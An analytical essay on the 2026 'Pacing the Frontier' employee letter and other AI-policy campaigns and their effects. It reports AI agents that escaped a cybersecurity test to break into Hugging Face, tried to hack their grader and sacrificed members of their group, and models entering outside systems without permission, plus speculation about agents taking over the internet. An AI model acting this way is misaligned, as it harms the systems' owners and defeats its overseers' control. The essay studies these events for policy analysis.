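On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. The signatories asked the government to help develop the means of pacing AI development in case the world needed them, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of development rather than stopping it.

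In the four months after the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in outside evaluators, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. The letter may have contributed to some of these decisions, but the evidence that it did is weak in every case. A break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, which became public about a week before the letter, explains more of what happened than the letter does.

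### Who signed

The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, because its competitors would carry on. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

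The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the first day's list and counted 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names, even though some of their bosses had signed.

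The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes figures that Andrew Trask compiled on the first evening by comparing the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

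LinkedIn gives only a rough estimate of workforce size, but the shares of staff who signed the 2026 letter were clearly small. By comparison, about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter that brought Sam Altman back. The 2026 signatories also didn't threaten to resign, so their employers had little to fear from them.

The letter's strength was its signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of the company's co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz noted that the one conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's xAI.

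OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter was an unusual employee petition because Anthropic's chief executive signed it alongside his staff and it was aimed at the government. Google's staff, by comparison, had petitioned their own chief executive in 2018. The 2026 letter was mainly useful for showing where people at rival companies stood. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Employees of Google and OpenAI had tried something similar in February, when they told each other their positions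 on military AI. In both cases, knowing that rivals shared a worry didn't commit any company to act on it.

### Why people who disagreed could sign

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the request as one for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". That condition greatly widened support, because people could sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or might never be needed.

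A simple inequality shows why. It makes sense to prepare for a slowdown if

r × G > K

where r is the chance that the world will need one, G is the benefit of being able to slow down at that point, and K is the cost of preparing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ability to slow down would be worth 100 times what the tools cost. Anyone who puts the chance above 1% should then support building them. A call to slow down immediately would win over only those who think the time has already come.

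Signatories of the letter expressed different views on slowing or stopping AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

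The letter's wording also helped. Mowshowitz points out that "pacing" was a new term, without the history of "pause" or "shutdown", and that signatories didn't have to endorse any particular account of how AI might go wrong. The 2023 pause letter asked for a specific halt and at first got no signatures from OpenAI.

Nobody can tell from the total how many signatories want AI development to slow down now. A government that wanted to do nothing could fairly point out that many signatories had so far asked it only to prepare.

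### Too soft, too convenient or too trusting?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, went through the letter clause by clause and called it decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. The letter opens with the hope that AI could help create a much better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, officials would close it at once, and it would look bad for the engineers to start by praising how the bridge improved commutes.

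He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous, and that the public would take it to mean AI systems that hack companies while many signatories meant machines that outcompete humanity. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two other things the signatories wanted time for, could restrain an AI that was improving itself. But he welcomed the sentence about losing control and the admission that society might need more time.

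Mowshowitz agreed that the text understated the danger but defended its ambiguity as necessary to get so many signatures. He is probably right, since Altman and Amodei did not sign the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which was much blunter and called for a ban. But a vague request is also easier to satisfy with a vague response, so Soares's complaint concerns the letter's likely effect as well as its style.

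Other critics suspected the companies' motives. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules that govern it to suit itself. There are grounds for suspicion. OpenAI worked on the wording of a letter that its own employees then signed, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep today's leaders ahead. In September Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The letter also came out days after some of the same companies publicly supported open-weight models, whose developers might find pacing rules hardest to comply with.

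The companies do have a legitimate reason to involve the government. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed. The letter also doesn't propose a licence or any other rule that would keep small companies out. The charge of regulatory capture will be easier to judge once someone drafts rules that specify who would have to obey them.

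Another objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones caught up. This would be a strong argument against slowing down alone, but the signatories asked for an international effort because no country wants to slow down alone. Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. It is harder to know whether China would agree to limits and whether anyone could check that it kept to them. The signatories didn't say how to check, and "technical tools" presumably includes methods that don't exist yet.

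### The break-in came first

The table sets out the main events of 2026 and how far the letter can account for each.

| Date | Event | Evidence that the letter helped cause it |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic publishes research on AI that improves itself | None, because it came first |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI halts some of its own work | None |
| 28 July | Employees publish the letter | |
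| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and commits Anthropic to outside evaluators, and Altman makes a similar promise | Weak |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Weak |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs up four outside evaluators | Weak |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Weak |

Anthropic was moving toward support for tools to pace AI development before the letter. When it endorsed the letter, it said its June research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, had pointed to the need for such tools.

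Then, in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. The incident gave people outside the companies a concrete example of AI acting out of its developers' control. Mowshowitz had thought it too early to force companies to slow down, but after the break-in he thought OpenAI might have to stop and fix its models. Altman had said on a podcast that the company had already done so, at least in part. If so, OpenAI was the first company to slow down after the incident, and the letter did not prompt it to.

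The break-in probably also led some people to sign the letter. Viemccoy wrote that "recent events" had shown the need to spend more on making AI behave as intended. News of the letter got out before it was published, so its organisers may have started work before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the attack. But many people signed after hearing about the attack.

The break-in creates the same problem as in the study of the American women's movement. If it led people to sign the letter and also led companies to change their policies, the signatures and the policy changes would be correlated even if the letter had no effect.

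### Amodei's September essay

An Anthropic researcher's resignation made the news in early September. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do.

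Amodei described those agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that had sacrificed some of its members for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic had had milder incidents, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

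He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

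Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the letter and linked to it, but neither of his two reasons was pressure from staff. He had signed the letter six weeks earlier, so it can hardly have persuaded him that pacing was desirable. The evidence about the break-in had changed since then. METR had published its investigation on 26 August, and Amodei cited it when he described how the agents behaved.

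He also wrote that a pause had made little sense when the 2023 pause letter came out, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. If the models' capabilities decided the matter for him in 2023, they probably did in 2026 too.

The letter may still have made the essay easier to write, because more than a thousand people at rival companies had already called for the same kind of preparation and Amodei could present pacing as a view held across the industry. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the other largest AI companies quickly joined his call.

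Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The most likely cause is competition. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the promise as a response to Anthropic's, and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) places it after both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's announcement.

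Staff may have contributed to this in less visible ways than signing a letter. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he claimed, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He has an interest in believing this, but it fits Belfield's argument that scarce researchers have bargaining power. It also suggests that people can influence a company by turning down its job offer and explaining why.

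### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

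- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. It left open making the measures law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, treated it as a finished achievement.

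The wording of the accord suggests that hacking incidents influenced it more than the letter did. Companies are to make sure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to these failures.

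The four layers don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is an agreement among American companies, whereas the signatories had asked for an international effort. At most, the White House learned from the letter that many people in the industry would accept some restraint. A similar set of voluntary commitments in July 2023 didn't stop Google from releasing a model without a safety report less than two years later.

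### How much can the evaluators see?

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November and presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

OpenAI is giving three outside groups limited access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

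Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

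These rules matter most for problems a company doesn't know about or doesn't want to discuss. An evaluator can test a model without talking to anyone, but may need a worried engineer to tell it which model to test. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

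Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Both companies now let outsiders see more than they did in July, which is useful for pacing because an agreement to slow down does little if nobody can check compliance. But the signatories had not specifically asked for evaluators, and there is only weak evidence that their letter led to the programmes.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to guard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend).

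Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay, which he described as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his paragraph about the delay in full. Amodei headed it "Pacing the Frontier", but he credited neither the letter nor his staff. The 546 Anthropic employees who signed in July may still have influenced the decision, since a chief executive may prefer to present a decision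 as his own, but the public record contains no direct evidence that they did.

Anthropic may also have delayed training for political reasons. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power was about to shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions were growing. In the essay that revealed the delay, Amodei proposed a federal law with risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a company that already follows its own proposals is better placed to argue for them. But Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and news of a delay was unlikely to please new shareholders, so the decision probably did reflect some real concern about safety.

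Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought the model behind this figure slightly underestimated the effect.

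The two figures measure different things. Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but did not stop its research, so it can use those weeks to find better methods and start the run with them in January. The delay may still achieve Amodei's main aim, because engineers can secure a system in six weeks even if the wider race hardly slows.

The 14-day waiting period got less attention but could matter more. Lifland estimated that applying it for the whole time that AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that one company's voluntary steps change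 the overall speed very little.

Anthropic slowed down on its own, but only as much as it could while its rivals carried on. This supports what the signatories had written in July.

### What has Washington done about the request?

The signatories' only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The closest thing to a response came in September, around the time of a Chinese state visit. The White House took steps to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other, and it encouraged further cooperation. Amodei praised this in a footnote to his November essay.

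The hotline is international and has American support, so it meets part of the description. A government could use it to warn another about a dangerous AI system, and officials who get used to sharing such warnings may find it easier to negotiate broader agreements. But governments can't use it to measure how fast a company is automating its research or to check whether a country has kept a promise to slow down. The signatories mainly wanted tools that could do these things, and that request remains unmet.

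Even Amodei has not made international coordination his main focus recently. His November proposals were mainly for American law, and Lifland criticised him for saying little about coordination between countries. Lifland's group believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead.

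The outcome scores a 1. The government has brought the companies together and opened a channel to China, but it has not begun the work the signatories asked for. The evidence that the letter led to either step is weak, since the hacking incidents also gave Washington a reason to take both.

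## When have campaigns changed government decisions on AI?

The employees who signed the 2026 pacing letter wanted the US government to take new action, and it mostly didn't. Other campaigns aimed at governments have been more successful, particularly those meant to block or delay something. Companies' open letters to lawmakers also have a good record.

| Campaign | Demand | Outcome | Evidence that the campaign caused it |
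|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letters, 2015 and 2017 | Ban the weapons, or at least prevent an arms race | 1 | Weak |
| Anthropic on California's SB 1047, 2024 | Soften the AI safety bill | 2 | Strong |
| Opponents of SB 1047, 2024 | Veto the bill | 3 | Moderate |
| Supporters of SB 1047, 2024–2025 | A state law on catastrophic AI risks | 0 in 2024, 2 in 2025 | Moderate |
| State officials, 2025 | Stop Congress from banning state AI laws | 3 | Moderate |
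| European companies, 2025 | Delay the EU AI Act by two years | 2 | Weak |
| Open-weights letter, 2026 | Avoid restrictions on downloadable models | 2 | Weak |

### Eleven years without a weapons treaty

The 2015 letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (2015) eventually counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), the first signatories included 14 current and past presidents of organisations in the field.

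Governments had been discussing the subject at the United Nations since 2014, before the letter was published. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Toby Walsh, who later led the KAIST boycott, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along". It may have helped, since governments agreed in December 2016 to replace their informal meetings with a formal group of experts, but campaign groups and several governments also wanted that change.

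*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) can't have led to the expert group, because it begins by welcoming the group. Scroll.in reported that about 116 AI and robotics experts, including Elon Musk, were behind the letter. They offered technical advice and asked governments to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race". Governments could satisfy most of that by holding more meetings, and they did hold more.

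There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, but Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that diplomats doubted governments would agree. In November seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at a week-long conference in Geneva. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that had written to South Korea about KAIST, counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

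According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. They gave themselves until 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

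The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can stop an agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a ban. The chance that all of them would accept is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%

The real odds of a ban are worse, because the countries with the most advanced weapons programmes have the most to lose from one. The scientists also had no way to put pressure on those countries. Refusing to visit, as researchers could do with KAIST, would not have worked on the Russian army, for example, because it didn't need their visits.

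Governments that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate their own treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did for landmines in 1997. That would be quicker, but the treaty wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

### Two coalitions write to the governor

Californian politicians can pass a law without consensus, so a campaign there has a better chance of producing one. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI from causing mass deaths or very costly cyberattacks. It applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could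 have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

Anthropic won changes before the final vote. Wiener accepted several amendments in August and said they had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others", as quoted by Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the main ones:

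- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- An existing agency took over the duties of a planned new regulator.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model was exempt.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei then sent a letter on the bill's pros and cons. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described the letter as cautious support. Most of the bill's other opponents continued to oppose it.

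Supporters of California's SB 1047 had a longer list of names than its opponents. A press release from the bill's sponsors, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024), listed over 70 academic researchers, more than 180 artists, several large unions and 7,000 petition signatures. Over 4,000 people phoned the governor's office. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement that testing powerful models for severe harms was "feasible and appropriate", according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill, so some of its staff were publicly contradicting their employer.

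Opponents of the bill also wrote letters. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* describes one organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator and signed by over 140 companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) asked Newsom to veto it.

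Some of the opponents' claims were misleading. The Y Combinator letter said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". *Lies and deception*, a commentary critical of the bill's opponents, calls this "flatly untrue". An earlier version of the bill did make it perjury to certify compliance falsely, but that is a different offence, and Wiener had removed the provision by the final vote.

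Eight Democratic members of Congress from California argued in a letter to Newsom on 15 August that methods for measuring AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected proven harms such as deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). They also worried about open-source developers, who can't control what other people do with their software after releasing it. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, similarly feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could be liable after someone else modified it.

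### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

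Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, called this reasoning hard to believe because nobody had opposed the bill for being too easy on small models. That claim about the opposition is roughly right. Some researchers did think computing power was a poor measure of risk, but the letters against the bill mostly complained that it would burden too many developers.

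Parts of the message resemble the opponents' letters. Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and the members of Congress had warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy". Newsom also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Zoe Lofgren, who led the congressional group, said she had argued in her letters for a framework based on "empirical data". But politicians often use such phrases, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the letters influenced him.

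Supporters of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, suspected that donors had influenced Governor Newsom's decision to veto it. Astral Codex Ten singles out the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The suspicion is plausible, but it comes from unnamed people on the losing side. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), a more neutral report, also describes strong pressure on Newsom from "an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry".

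The cost theory explains the veto fairly well. In a poll that both sides helped word, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, but few would base their vote for governor on an AI bill, so Newsom risked little by disappointing them. The 120 employees could have hurt their own companies by resigning, but not Newsom. Opponents had something like an exit threat, even when they didn't state it in their letters, because investors could give money to another politician and companies could expand in another state.

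### What survived in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of expert advisers on AI. It included Fei-Fei Li, the scientist who had warned Google colleagues about publicity over Project Maven and written against SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrower bill, to follow the group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

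| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plans | Publish and follow them | Publish and follow them |
| Penalties | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million for each violation of the law's rules |
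| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

The fight over SB 1047 shaped SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills, but the second was milder, leaving out the shutdown and audit rules and the power to sue over catastrophic harm. After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters had warned companies that the next bill would be harsher.

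It is less clear that the letters supporting SB 1047 led Newsom to sign SB 53. They helped make AI catastrophe an issue he felt he had to address, and the expert group gave him a version he could accept. But SB 53 also burdened the companies much less. Anthropic endorsed it, and most large developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Supporters of SB 1047 got about half of what they had wanted, a year late, and there is moderate evidence that their campaign was one reason.

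### The 99–1 vote

SB 53 would have had little effect if Congress had banned states from regulating AI, which it nearly did while Wiener was revising the bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that companies couldn't follow fifty different sets of state rules, and several of the largest technology companies lobbied for it.

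Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress on 16 May, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states followed on 3 June. They objected that Congress would suspend state AI laws without offering federal rules to replace them. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors sent their own letter, which made it harder to present the dispute as Democrats against business.

The Senate's version tied the ban on state AI laws to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had opposed the ban partly because her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She agreed with Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. Child safety groups and populist conservatives, including Steve Bannon, attacked the compromise. Blackburn dropped it on 30 June and proposed removing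 the ban. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early the next morning.

The vote count makes the ban look more unpopular than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the ban was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Her decision mattered most, and several groups pressed her within a few days. The letters probably helped by showing Republican senators that officials in their own party would object. The evidence that the letters helped is moderate, because child safety groups and Bannon's supporters were pressing for the same result.

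Unlike most campaigners, state officials had power of their own. A governor can campaign against a senator, and an attorney general can go to court. Both also represented institutions that stood to lose authority, so senators could expect them to keep fighting.

In late 2025, supporters of the ban tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose it, and Congress left it out. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a law overriding state rules it considered too burdensome.

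An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. The order can still discourage legislators who want to avoid a lawsuit or a funding dispute. The Senate vote therefore still rates a 3, but the officials who won it have had to keep defending the result.

### Europe's delay

On 3 July 2025, two days after the Senate vote, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI company Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the EU AI Act for two years. The act, which became law in 2024, was due to apply its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from August 2026. The companies wanted the delay to cover the rules for general-purpose models as well.

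A Commission spokesman refused the next day, saying there would be "no grace period" and "no pause". The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But in November, the Commission proposed delaying many of the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026.

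The companies got much of what they had asked for, but their letter isn't the most likely reason. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already said in June 2025 that she wouldn't rule out a delay if the standards weren't ready. Several governments wanted lighter rules to help European companies compete, and the Trump administration was attacking European technology law. The letter added to this pressure, but the Commission initially refused its request.

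### The letter for open-weight models

In July 2026 the Trump administration was debating what to do about Chinese open-weight AI models, which were improving quickly. Anyone can download, modify and run open-weight models on their own computers. On 24 July, American companies led by Microsoft published a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The companies also wanted more public support for computing power and shared training data, and protection for distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another.

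NVIDIA's version of the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM and Palantir. By 3 August the letter had more than 270, according to Microsoft's version (2026). OpenAI signed late (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Anthropic didn't sign.

The companies accepted that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults more easily in an open model. Amodei gave more weight to the risk that a dangerous open model would stay in circulation. Both sides could cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had signed the letter. OpenAI's agents had escaped even though the company kept its models closed, but OpenAI could shut them down.

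Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out.

On 4 August, 11 days after the letter, White House officials met technology companies to go through a voluntary plan for testing advanced models before release. The plan would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption was for models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that exempt models might have to undergo tests if their abilities increased sharply.

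The evidence that the letter caused the exemption is weak, even though the timing suggests a link. Officials had been working on the plan since an executive order on 2 June, and David Sacks, the White House adviser, had already championed open-weight AI in public. There was also a practical reason for the exemption, since the plan was about models with the most advanced hacking abilities and open models weren't yet as capable as the best closed ones.

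The companies got less of the support they wanted. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August that the White House had left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not issued a broad policy against distillation or banned Chinese open models outright, though it was restricting what public bodies could buy. The outcome scores a 2.

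### Do business letters work better?

Campaigns that companies led or made up much of won at least part of their demand in all four cases in the table. Other campaigns did so in two of three, counting SB 53 as a partial win. These are too few cases to prove much, and the count leaves out companies' defeats. Technology companies lobbied for the ban on state AI laws and lost 99–1, and some of their trade groups failed to stop SB 53.

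Campaigners' goals seem to matter as much as who the campaigners are, because blocking government action is easier than securing it. Supporters of SB 1047 needed the approval of both chambers and the governor, so opponents lost both votes but still got the outcome they wanted when the governor vetoed the bill. A treaty on autonomous weapons needs the agreement of every government in the negotiations, so Russia can block it alone. State officials also had the easier task in 2025, since they were trying to remove a provision from a bill. Companies more often want to keep governments from acting, so they usually have this advantage.

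Europe is an exception because delaying the AI Act required a new law. The delay is also the clearest case of a letter that didn't work by itself. The Commission rejected the letter's request for a delay within a day, then changed its position over the following months, when companies and governments could press their case in private and the missing standards had become harder to ignore.

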